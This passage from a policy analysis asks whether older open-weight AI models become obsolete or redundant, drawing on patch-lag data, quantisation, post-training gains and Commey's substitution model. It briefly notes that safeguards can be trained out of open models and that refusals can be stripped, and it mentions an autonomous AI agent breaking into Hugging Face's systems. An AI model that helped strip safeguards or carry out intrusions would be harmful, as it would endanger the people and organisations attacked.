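In this example, defenders gain more from deploying faster than from a longer lag. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured λ or d. The formula also leaves out faulty fixes, defenders who never deploy, and differences among defenders.

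### How long known flaws stay open

Software updates give some idea of how long defences take to deploy. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a fix became available to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and about 8% were still open after a year. Mass attacks on such flaws typically appeared within about five days.

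A government agency had publicly listed these flaws as urgent, so organisations probably repair ordinary flaws more slowly. A lag of 4 to 7 months is long enough for most organisations to install an existing fix, but not for the slowest ones. Defenders also need time to find the flaw and write the fix.

Attackers do exploit organisations that are slow to install fixes. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain and three allied countries reported that in 2022 attackers exploited older flaws more often than newly disclosed ones. One of the most exploited was a flaw in Fortinet's network software that the company had fixed in 2019 and that had also been on the agencies' lists for the previous two years. For 2023, however, the agencies found that attackers had first exploited most of the top flaws before a fix was available.

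If an organisation never installs the fix, the capability needed to attack it, θ, stays the same. The contested harm then becomes a fixed-threshold harm for that organisation, and a model from several years ago can remain good enough to attack it. Hospitals and small companies with old equipment are plausible examples, since they often have few staff to maintain it.

An old model may add little even against unpatched systems. Attackers can often find ready-made code for exploiting a well-known flaw, so they don't need an AI model to write it. Slow patching leaves many targets exposed, but that doesn't mean old models are responsible for the danger. A model matters more when no such code exists, as with a flaw that a software company has only just disclosed.

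New software brings new flaws, and some of them may be simple enough for an old model to find. Developers can remove these flaws by checking the code with a newer model before release, but if they don't, an attacker can find them with the old one. Because the attacker can keep using the same model for years, defenders have to repeat this check for every new program.

Zhang raises two more doubts about the defenders' advantage. An attacker needs only one attack to succeed, whereas a defender must guard every way in. Defenders also can't fully trust today's AI tools to change critical systems, since a mistake could shut them down, while attackers can tolerate more failures. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the view that AI favours attackers in the short term.

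Defenders may also lack access to the best models. Because Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, most organisations could not use it on their own software. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a state agency or an organised criminal group can often obtain an equivalent by theft or through intermediaries, while defenders with few resources often can't. In the paper's baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and scattered defenders take about 1.43. Those figures are assumptions, but if such attackers do find substitutes sooner, restricting the newest models weakens the process that is supposed to make old ones obsolete.

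Obsolescence probably does limit the harm that older open models can do to well-run organisations, which have access to better tools and install fixes within weeks. The argument is much weaker for organisations that lack these tools or install fixes slowly, and attackers can search for them.

### Fraud

Fraud combines both kinds of harm. A scam email has to get past an automatic filter and then persuade someone. The email provider can update the filter for all its customers at once, so messages that an old model writes may stop getting through.

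People don't get better at spotting fraud as quickly as technical defences do. They learn to recognise particular scams only slowly, and new potential victims are always appearing. An old language model that can already write a fluent, friendly message in the victim's language may remain persuasive for years, so this part of fraud behaves more like a fixed-threshold harm.

After a scam message reaches its target, banks can still make the fraud harder by delaying unusual payments or asking customers to confirm them. These checks work regardless of which model wrote the message, and they could make a persuasive email worth less to a criminal. They don't help when the victim insists on paying or when the criminal wants something other than money.

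Blackmail with fake sexual images is the hardest harm to make obsolete. In 2024 the Internet Watch Foundation reported that such images seemed closely linked to financial extortion, and that criminals no longer needed a real intimate picture from a child to make a threat. Better spam filters may block some threats, but the victim's fear depends on what friends and family would think of the picture, and an image generator from 2022 can already make a convincing fake.

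## How an old model changes after release

Comparing a model's capability c with a threshold θ treats the model as finished at release. The weights stay the same, but people keep finding ways to run the model on cheaper computers and get better answers from it, which weakens the argument from obsolescence. Meanwhile, the model's information goes out of date and smaller models overtake it. For language models, these changes have so far mattered more than the improvements.

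### Fitting a model onto a home computer

A computer runs a language model at a useful speed only if the weights fit in fast memory, usually the memory on a graphics card. The space they take up is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters, such as the largest Llama 2, needs 140 GB. People can shrink it through quantisation, which means rounding every weight to a coarser scale. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model needs 35 GB. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, so the rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, though usually not much until people go below 4 bits.

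| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |

A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. CloudPrice, a site that compares AI service prices, estimates that Llama 2 70B needs 168 GB at 16 bits, a fifth more than the weights alone. Adding a fifth to the 4-bit version gives 42 GB. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory, so quantisation cuts the number of cards needed from six to two.

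Few users have to do the conversion themselves. According to The AI Wire, the number of Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, the single-file format for personal computers, grew by 464% in the first seven months of 2026, while repositories for Transformers, the standard programming library for language models, grew by 16%. Model developers publish few of these conversions. Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models. Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, reports from the same Hugging Face review that Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised models, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the site.

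These figures count pages, and one model can have dozens of conversions that hardly anyone downloads. They also don't separate old models from new ones. But they show that a developer who publishes weights meant for data centres can expect other people to make versions that run on home computers, and the developer cannot recall those versions either.

Quantisation helps much less with the largest models. The AI Wire reports that there are GGUF versions of models with up to about 2.8 trillion parameters, but at 4 bits a model of that size still needs about 1,400 GB. Organisations with their own servers can use models of this class, as Hugging Face did after an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. Closed models refused to analyse the captured attack code, so its team used a quantised copy of GLM-5.2, an open model with 753 billion parameters, which is too large to run on a gaming computer.

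Home computers also gain the abilities of large models when developers train new small models that match them. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in August 2025 that a single RTX 5090, a graphics card that cost under $2,500, could run open models as good as the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch added that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real-world use may be somewhat longer. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research through late October 2026, contains no newer estimate.

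A comparison from 2026 is consistent with that range. The AI testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an "intelligence index". *Qwen3.8 27B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives 52 points to Alibaba's open model, which has 27 billion parameters, and 48 to Anthropic's hosted model. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 in February, six months before Willison (2026) reported Qwen's score in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Willison noted that two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters had scored only one point higher than Qwen.

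The comparison has weaknesses. Sonnet 4.6 was not Anthropic's most capable model, so the lag behind the frontier was probably longer than six months. An RTX 5090 can hold Qwen3.8 27B only in quantised form, which may score a little lower than the version tested. The result also depends heavily on the benchmarks. Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on a later version of the index, against a median of 11 for comparable models, and Artificial Analysis describes it as slow and very wordy.

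### Getting better results from the same weights

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that people apply to a model after its main training and sorts them into five kinds.

- Tool use, such as training the model to operate a web browser.
- Prompting methods, such as asking the model to work through a problem step by step.
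- Scaffolding, meaning software that calls the model repeatedly so that it can plan, act and check its work. Most of what people now call agent software belongs here.
- Solution selection, which means generating many answers and picking the best.
- Data generation, which means producing new examples for further training, often with another model.

Davidson and colleagues compared these techniques by estimating how much extra training would produce the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power C reaches a certain score using a technique, and a model without the technique would need C′ to reach that score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C. For example, if each tenfold increase in training adds 10 points on some benchmark, a prompting method that adds 7 points is equivalent to 10^0.7, or about 5 times the training. One that adds 13 points is equivalent to about 20 times.

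The 2023 paper "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviewed techniques for improving models after their initial training. Most of them raised performance on at least one benchmark as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would have, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Further training to add them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The review relied on published results, not new experiments. Different techniques help with different tasks, so their gains can't simply be multiplied together.

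Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. By a rough conversion at that rate, a technique that improves an old model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute makes up for about 11 months of progress by newer models, and one equivalent to a twentyfold increase makes up for about 20 months. This overstates how far the old model catches up, because people can apply most of the same techniques to new models, and developers now build several of them in from the start. The techniques therefore raise the old model's capability much more reliably than they narrow its gap with the newest models.

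Solution selection, which means generating several answers and keeping the best, suits someone running a model at home especially well. If an old model solves a problem in 20% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The true figure is lower because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The method also requires an easy way to recognise a correct answer. Someone writing malicious code can run each program and try again until one works, but someone following laboratory instructions may learn that an answer was wrong only after weeks of work.

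Recent results show how much a released model can gain from further training. DeepSeek and others trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B to reason at length before answering. Epoch collected scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science where guessing earns about 25%, and MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Date | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Artificial Analysis index (2025 version) |
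|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's original chat version | September 2024 | 47 | 70 | 26 |
| DeepSeek's version, trained on answers from R1 | January 2025 | 62 | 74 | 41 |
| QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning version | March 2025 | 59 | 76 | 48 |

In four months, with no added parameters, the model went from level with Claude 3 Opus on GPQA (47) to slightly above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (60). Researchers at Stanford and other institutions got a similar result with far less effort when their s1.1-32B scored 63.6 after training on only 1,000 worked examples. The smaller rise on MMLU-Pro suggests that the extra training mostly improved how the model used what it had already learned.

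DeepSeek's models provide a second measurement, on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on a scale where the original GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1. R1, which DeepSeek made by further training the base version of V3, scores 139.9, and an updated R1 from May 2025 scores 142.2. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 9-point gain from V3 to the updated R1 equals about eight months of frontier progress.

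That gain cost more than Davidson and colleagues' figure of 1%. By Epoch's estimates, total training compute rose by about a fifth from V3 to the updated R1. Few individuals could afford that much compute, but anyone can download the updated model.

Not every modification helps. DeepHermes 3, which Nous Research built on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, scored 38 on GPQA, while Mistral's own chat version scored 46. Nous may have had aims other than benchmark scores. These experiments used models less than a year old. Tests that keep an old open model fixed and change only the prompts, tools or agent software are much rarer, so it is unclear how much those methods alone would improve a model from 2023.

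A new model can make an older one more useful while also replacing it. DeepSeek improved Qwen2.5-32B with answers from its newer model, R1, and the Stanford group's 1,000 examples also used R1's reasoning. R1 is too large for a home computer, but the improved Qwen2.5-32B needs only 16 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight.

Casper and colleagues note that further training can also undo any model's safeguards, and Tse and colleagues add that once one person has done this, many others can use the modified copy.

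### What goes out of date

A model's knowledge stops where its training data ends, often well before release. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, and Artificial Analysis' *Llama 3.3 Instruct 70B* lists its training data as ending in December 2023. Users will get poor answers about software, companies or people that appeared after that.

How much outdated knowledge reduces harm depends on the task. Textbook chemistry stays valid, and a scam email needs no recent facts. Outdated knowledge matters more for attacks on current software, because an old model's training data contain nothing about flaws discovered later. A user can supply the missing information by pasting in documents or connecting the model to a search tool. In a report from October 2026, Epoch found that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received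 the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. The published fixes contained the information it needed, but using them required one of the strongest open models of the day.

Older models can also take in less text at a time. Artificial Analysis' *Llama 2 Chat 7B* gives that model's limit as 4,000 tokens, or about six pages. Qwen3.8 27B can take 256,000. Agent software fills a model's input with instructions, files and records of earlier steps, so much of it won't work with a six-page limit. Further training can extend the limit, but the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' list that rely on long inputs will generally do more for a newer model.

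Support from other companies fades too. According to Artificial Analysis, no company now offers Llama 2 Chat 70B through an API, though CloudPrice still lists prices from five providers, which may be out of date. If hosting has ended, people without the hardware to run the model have lost an easy way to use it, but others with the weights can still run it. Programs also drop old file formats. In August 2023 llama.cpp, the most widely used program for running quantised models, adopted GGUF and stopped reading files in the format it replaced. This inconvenienced owners, but they could still use their models by converting the files or keeping an old copy of the program.

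### Old and new models on the same hardware

An old model loses most of its value when a newer one can do more with the same amount of memory. The table gives Epoch's May 2026 ECI scores for open models, with ranges showing the uncertainty in each score.

| Model | Released | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | ECI score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 140 GB | 35 GB | 113.1 | 109.1 to 116.8 |
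| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 16 GB | 4 GB | 115.5 | 104.6 to 121.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 131.1 | 127.5 to 136.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | February 2026 | 70 GB | 17.5 GB | 144.9 | 141.0 to 151.4 |

At the same precision, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B needs half as much memory as Llama 2 70B, and it scores 32 points higher, a bigger gap than the 24 points between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5. It also runs much faster, because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Llama 2 70B at 4 bits per parameter and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B at 8 bits would each take 35 GB of memory, so at that size rounding would degrade the newer model less.

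Epoch scored the version of the Qwen model that Alibaba hosts, which may perform a little better than the downloadable weights, but the 32-point gap is much larger than such a difference. Better methods would probably not close the gap either. If further training added 9 points to Llama 2 70B, as it did to DeepSeek-V3, the model would score about 122, which is roughly the score of Llama 3 70B from April 2024 and still 23 points below the Qwen model.

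A year after Llama 2 70B came out, Llama 3.1 8B, with about a ninth of the parameters, scored at least as well, within the margin of error. Quantisation had cut the memory needed for Llama 2 70B from 140 to 35 GB. Switching to Llama 3.1 8B cut it further, to 4 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

The index averages many tests, however, and none of them measures usefulness for a particular crime. A smaller model has less room to store obscure facts, so Llama 2 70B could in principle recall something that Llama 3.1 8B does not. The gap between 2023 and 2026 models is too wide for this to matter in most tasks, but an average score can't show that it never matters.

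### When wider access to an old model adds harm

If quantisation allows a million more people to run a model from 2023, but they can already run a better model on the same computers, the older one gives them nothing new. Wider access to an old model therefore adds harm only where no newer model of the same size serves the purpose better, or where the old model has a property that the newer ones lack. The old model must also be good enough for the harm in question (c ≥ θ), whatever computer it runs on.

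A large model is most likely to meet the first condition soon after release, before anyone has trained a small model that matches it. For Llama 2 70B, that period lasted about a year on the ECI measure. During that time, quantised versions gave people with home computers abilities that no smaller open model could offer. Wider access has added little since then, at least for general tasks.

Image generators are more likely to meet the second condition. Stable Diffusion 1.5 met it when its official successor was released without the older model's ability to generate pornography. Version 1.5 also needs little memory, so people with cheap computers can use it for this purpose.

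Filtering training data could create the same situation for language models. Casper and colleagues review studies in which leaving text about dangerous biology out of the training data produced models with much less of that knowledge. Removing knowledge from a trained model is difficult, so filtering before training can produce a more lasting safeguard than training a finished model to refuse. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. Results vary, though, and another team found that its filtering did not work on gpt-oss.

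If developers successfully filtered dangerous knowledge out of the training data for nearly every capable new open model, only old models would still contain it. A single unfiltered new model of the same size would make the old ones redundant again. A user who already had the relevant documents could give them to a filtered model, but a user who relied on the model for that knowledge could not.

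## Whether a later open model makes an earlier one redundant

An old open model adds nothing for someone who can run a better one on the same computer. This is the strongest form of the argument from obsolescence, because it needs no assumption about safeguards or which models misusers switch to. If an equally capable open model would have arrived anyway, recalling the first would achieve nothing after the second was released, since anyone who lost the first could download the second. Being unable to recall the first would then matter only between the two releases. How long that gap lasts depends on who needs the substitute and for what.

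### How the effect of a release fades

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey measures what a release gives a group of people beyond what they would have obtained anyway. Without the release, they might steal an equivalent model, train one, or wait for another developer to publish one. Commey assumes that each member of the group finds an adequate substitute at a constant average rate of λ per year. After t years, the chance that a given member has found one is 1 − e^(−λt). A release gives everyone the model at once, which raises that chance to 1. If the model's usefulness to the group is q, the access that the release adds after t years is

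q × e^(−λt)

The table gives the share of the original gain that remains, using Commey's baseline rates.

| Group | λ per year | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies | 0.95 | 62% | 39% | 15% | 6% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 70% | 50% | 25% | 12% |
| Opportunists | near 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

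Commey assumed these rates to illustrate the model. Commey says six quantities remain unmeasured, including the time sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute and the harm done by attackers who become capable only through an easy public release.

Opportunists are people who misuse a model because it is easy to get. They can't steal or train one, so Commey sets their rate of getting one by other means near zero, and the effect of the release never fades. This assumes that no other open model appears. Opportunists can download the next open model as easily as the last, so while developers keep publishing, their rate is at least the rate at which suitable open models arrive.

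The comparison between groups also depends on q. Commey's baseline makes the model slightly more useful to sophisticated adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With those values, the release adds more to the adversaries for the first seven months and more to the defenders after that, because the defenders' other options arrive more slowly. With different rates, the gain can last longer for adversaries instead. If adversaries had a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, with equal usefulness, the release would still add 82% of its original gain to adversaries after a year, but only 22% to defenders.

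### What a recall would achieve

Commey applies the formula to releases and does not discuss using it for recall, which is impossible once people hold the weights. Extending it to recall is an inference, but it helps estimate how much harm results from being unable to recall a model.

Suppose a developer could delete every copy of a model t years after publishing it. People who already had a substitute would lose nothing. The rest, a fraction e^(−λt) of the group, would go without until they found one, which would take 1/λ years on average. The average loss of access per member is therefore

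(1/λ) × e^(−λt) years

At Commey's baseline rates, if the model were deleted after one year, sophisticated adversaries would lose about 5 months of access on average and defenders about 8.5. If it were deleted after two years, adversaries would lose about 2 months and defenders about 4. Recall would therefore quickly become less useful against these adversaries, while taking more access from defenders than from them.

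Commey argues that restricting one model doesn't remove the capability of adversaries who already have a substitute, but can take a tool away from defenders. Restriction therefore makes sense only if the other misuse and the rare severe losses it prevents outweigh what the defenders lose.

The formula counts how many people would have found a substitute if they had been looking since the release date, but someone who already has the model has little reason to look. If their only alternative is to steal a model or train one, they will probably start when they lose the old one, and recall after two years would delay them by the full 12.6 months. If the substitute is a published model, they can get it the same day. The redundancy argument is therefore much stronger when the substitute is another open model than when it is something people must work to obtain.

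Commey's own model represents permanence more simply, as a one-time penalty of 0.38 for open weights with safeguards and 0.52 for open weights with few restrictions. For comparison, the best policy in the baseline scores −1.07 and the worst −1.96. These penalties are also assumptions, and they stay the same however soon a substitute arrives.

Even fast substitution may not settle whether publishing a model was a good idea. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was the best policy in 25.3% of cases where sophisticated adversaries were slowest to find substitutes, and in 12.9% where they were fastest. The level of opportunistic misuse made a larger difference. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases where such misuse was lowest and 38.2% where it was highest. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities,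 but they suggest that opportunistic misusers, who have the fewest alternatives, affect the result more than sophisticated adversaries do.

### How soon an equal model arrives

The best general evidence on λ comes from how far open models trail closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

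To calculate the lag, Epoch took the best open model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open model counted as having caught up if it outscored the older leader in at least 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data. This test is lenient, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher.

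Epoch warns that even this estimate of the gap may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis by people who run a private benchmark called WeirdML, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The analysis also notes that some tests might overstate the gap, since some testers run open models through outside hosting companies whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

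The average also hides large differences between capabilities.

| What the comparison covers | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Matching GPT-4 on WeirdML | More than a year | *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* |
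| First capable open reasoning model after OpenAI's o1-preview | About 4 months | *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* |

The last two rows come from *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which also uses WeirdML. On cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of about 4 months on narrow tests and about 7 months on more extended ones. In a June 2026 comparison based on Artificial Analysis's index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

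These lags show how soon an open model replaces a closed one. The wait for another open model to match or surpass one that is already open can be shorter. Epoch's scores for three strong open models give an idea of how long it is.

| Open model | Released | Score | Later open model from another developer | Score | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 145.8 | 2 months |
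| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | July 2025 | 145.8 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 2 months |

Some of the score differences are well within the margin of error, and three cases are too few for a reliable average. But if any of these developers had recalled its model six months after release, people who used it for general tasks could have switched to another that scored at least as well.

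An average wait of four months corresponds to a λ of 3 per year, much higher than Commey's 0.95. At that rate, 5% of a release's effect would remain after one year. If the average wait were seven months, 18% would remain.

However, these rates should not be put straight into the formula. Commey warns that the lag between release dates differs from the time a given person needs to obtain a usable substitute. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it recommended running the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on at least 64 AI processors. A state agency may have been able to use the model as a substitute that week, but someone with a gaming computer could not.

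An average can also hide a few capabilities that no later model replaces. Suppose later models can substitute for an earlier one in nine of ten harmful uses after four months on average, but never in the tenth. About 14% of the earlier model's original effect remains after one year and about 10% after two, when almost all of it comes from the tenth use. The effect from that use doesn't fade, yet a measure based on general benchmarks would show the earlier model as completely redundant.

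### Two sources for one harm

Redundancy means that a harm has a second source, not that the harm has shrunk. Suppose 100 people a year commit fraud with model A, and all of them would switch to model B if A disappeared. Deleting only one model would prevent no fraud, because people could still use the other. Deleting both would stop all 100 people, if they had no other means. Assessing each model separately would therefore make both look harmless, even though together they make all the fraud possible.

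A defender of the argument can reply that a developer controls only its own model. It is true that, for the developer of A, recall would achieve nothing and blaming permanence for the fraud would be a mistake. But the answer changes for anyone who can act on both models, such as a host that sets rules for everything on its site or a government that sets conditions for releases.

When developers can influence each other, the claim that an equal model would have arrived anyway is a prediction about competitors who may be making the same prediction. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises this problem for companies that count their competitors' expected systems when judging their own risk. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. If two developers each publish a dangerous model because they expect the other to do so, both predictions come true,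 but neither would have come true if both had held back.

How much this weakens the argument depends on how many developers can make a given model. If only two can, an agreement between them could change the outcome, but if ten in several countries can, one developer's restraint changes little because another will probably publish anyway. General capabilities are closer to the case with many developers, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have released strong open models within months of one another. Fewer developers can match the most capable open models, so an agreement is more likely to make a difference there.

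### Judging each release against the last

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus that openness should be judged by marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what is already available. Its 2026 successor kept this measure but warned that individually acceptable increases in risk can add up.

Suppose a certain kind of crime would happen 100 times a year without any open models. Reviewers approve any release that raises the number by no more than 10% over the previous release, and each new model raises it by exactly 10%.

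| Release | Crimes per year | Increase over the previous release | Increase over a world without open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 6 | 177 | 10% | 77% |
| 10 | 259 | 10% | 159% |

Every release passes the test, and the number of crimes more than doubles. If a new release came every four months, this would take a little over three years.

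The same example shows why considering each recall separately is misleading. If people always use the newest model, then once the tenth release is out, deleting any one of the first nine would prevent no crimes. Deleting the tenth would reduce crime only from 259 to 236 a year, because everyone would go back to the ninth. Yet the ten releases together account for 159 extra crimes a year, and preventing all of these would require deleting all ten.

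*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that, because open weights are permanent, judging an open release only against the developer's previous one is a "slippery slope". It also warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily let AI risk grow exponentially.

Developers also use different baselines. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some compare a model with an earlier state of the world, some with their own previous model, and some with competitors' models. The third release in the table adds 10% compared with the second and 33% compared with a world without open models. If a competitor had already published a model that raised crime to 130, the third release would add about 2% compared with that model. A developer free to choose its baseline could report any of these figures for the same release.

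*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* contrasts this with a European transport rule that new systems must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. That rule can work because the baseline is fairly stable. Transport operators also eventually retire old equipment. An open-weight developer can't retire a released model, so each release adds to the stock of models.

A fixed baseline also has problems. If nine developers have already raised the number of crimes from 100 to 236, refusing the tenth release would not reverse that increase, and a rule that blocked releases whenever crimes exceeded 100 would block the tenth model even if it added none. Defences may also have improved since the baseline year. Comparing a new release with existing models correctly shows what that release will change, but it gives the wrong answer about whether the whole series is acceptable.

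In the framework they wrote for Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues treat the added risk as minimal when a capability is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But they also ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold for release. They give no number for an acceptable total risk, which would be hard to divide among competitors because the first to publish could use up most of it.

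### If open releases stop

The redundancy argument assumes that someone will publish another open model. If nobody does, the latest one remains the best available.

Because the rates for separate routes add up, the formula can show the effect of stopping open releases. Suppose, for illustration, that Commey's 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries is 0.35 from their own efforts, such as theft and training, plus 0.60 from models that other developers publish. Opportunists depend entirely on published models, so their rate is 0.60. The table shows how much of a release's effect remains if open releases continue, and if they stop on the day the model comes out.

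| Group | Releases continue: 1 year | Releases continue: 2 years | Releases stop: 1 year | Releases stop: 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 39% | 15% | 70% | 50% |
| Opportunists | 55% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

If releases of open models stopped, the rate of obsolescence for opportunists would return to the zero that Commey assumes. They would keep the full benefit of the last model indefinitely, and the inability to recall it would matter just as much years later.

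Companies can stop releasing open models for commercial reasons. Meta no longer updates its Llama models, and Epoch AI lists Meta's newer Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. Alibaba has kept some of its largest models, including Qwen3-Max, behind an API while it continues to publish smaller ones. These are decisions about particular models, and other developers have filled the gap so far. But if the strongest developers all published only their smaller models, people would wait longer for an open model as capable as the strongest older ones.

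Developers can also delay a release for safety reasons. In August 2026 Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights, citing risks from misuse. OpenAI similarly took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2 after announcing it in 2019. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses a danger line in areas such as biological threats or cyber offence until developers have evaluated it again.

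If every developer obeyed a rule like this, the model just below the line would have no open successor in the dangerous capability, so it would never become redundant there. If researchers later discovered that it had actually been over the line, nobody could withdraw it. Tse and colleagues accept that the wider ecosystem, such as hosts and downstream developers, would then have to respond.

A legal ban could have a similar effect if, as the Astral Codex Ten essay predicts, it followed the first serious harm. People who already had the strongest open models, possibly including the one that did the harm, would then have no better one to switch to legally.

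A complete stop to open releases doesn't look likely soon. Commey describes American policy up to July 2026 as supporting open-weight models at home and Chinese policy as promoting open-source communities abroad. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk has so far left out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to publish. Commey notes that American chip export controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't prevent a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

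A stop also wouldn't prevent more groups from eventually making their own equivalent as training costs fall. That helps make an old model redundant for organisations with money and staff, but does little to replace it for opportunists.

Developers are more likely to stop openly releasing models with dangerous capabilities than to stop open releases altogether, because those who adopt safety rules would apply them to those capabilities first. Releases would continue in coding, translation and mathematics, so old models would still lose importance by every general measure. But they would not lose importance for the dangerous capabilities that made people worry about recall.

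### A substitute for which purpose?

Two models with the same average score can have very different abilities. If one scores 80 in biology and 20 in programming and another scores the reverse, both average 50, but the second cannot replace the first for someone who needs help with biology.

Commey defines a substitute relative to a particular capability and user. A model might be able to find software flaws but not to carry out an intrusion by itself. A capable model is also no substitute if it refuses the task, as Hugging Face found when hosted models would not analyse the attack on its systems.

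For a person who intends harm, a later model is a real substitute only if it

- can do the specific task at least as well,
- will do it, or lets the user remove its refusals,
- runs on a computer the user has or can rent without attracting attention, and
- works with the tools and adaptations the user depends on, or is good enough to justify replacing them.

For people who wanted pornography, Stable Diffusion 2.0 met the third condition but failed the first, which probably helped keep version 1.5 in use. Kimi K3 fails the third condition for nearly every individual. Old Llama models may have kept some of their users because of the fourth condition.

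This objection implies a longer wait for a substitute, but the wait may not be permanent. An old model needs only one adequate open replacement, which can come from any developer. People can usually strip the refusals from a new open-weight language model as they did from the old one. Small models also tend to match the large ones from about a year earlier, which solves the hardware problem. Each person has to adapt the new model only once, and can skip that work if somebody has already published an adapted version.

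A later open model may not replace an earlier one for a particular use if developers consistently leave the relevant knowledge out of new models, or if the use is so specialised that nobody adapts a newer model for it. In the second case, a user with an old adapted model could keep an ability that no newer model offers, even if newer models beat the old one on every benchmark.

Commey's proposals for reviewing a release would make these conditions easier to check. A developer would name each group the release affects, list the ways that group could obtain a substitute, and estimate how much capability the release adds over a stated period. The review would reopen if new foreign weights appeared or running costs fell sharply. If developers continued these records after release, they could show when a model had become redundant and for which groups.
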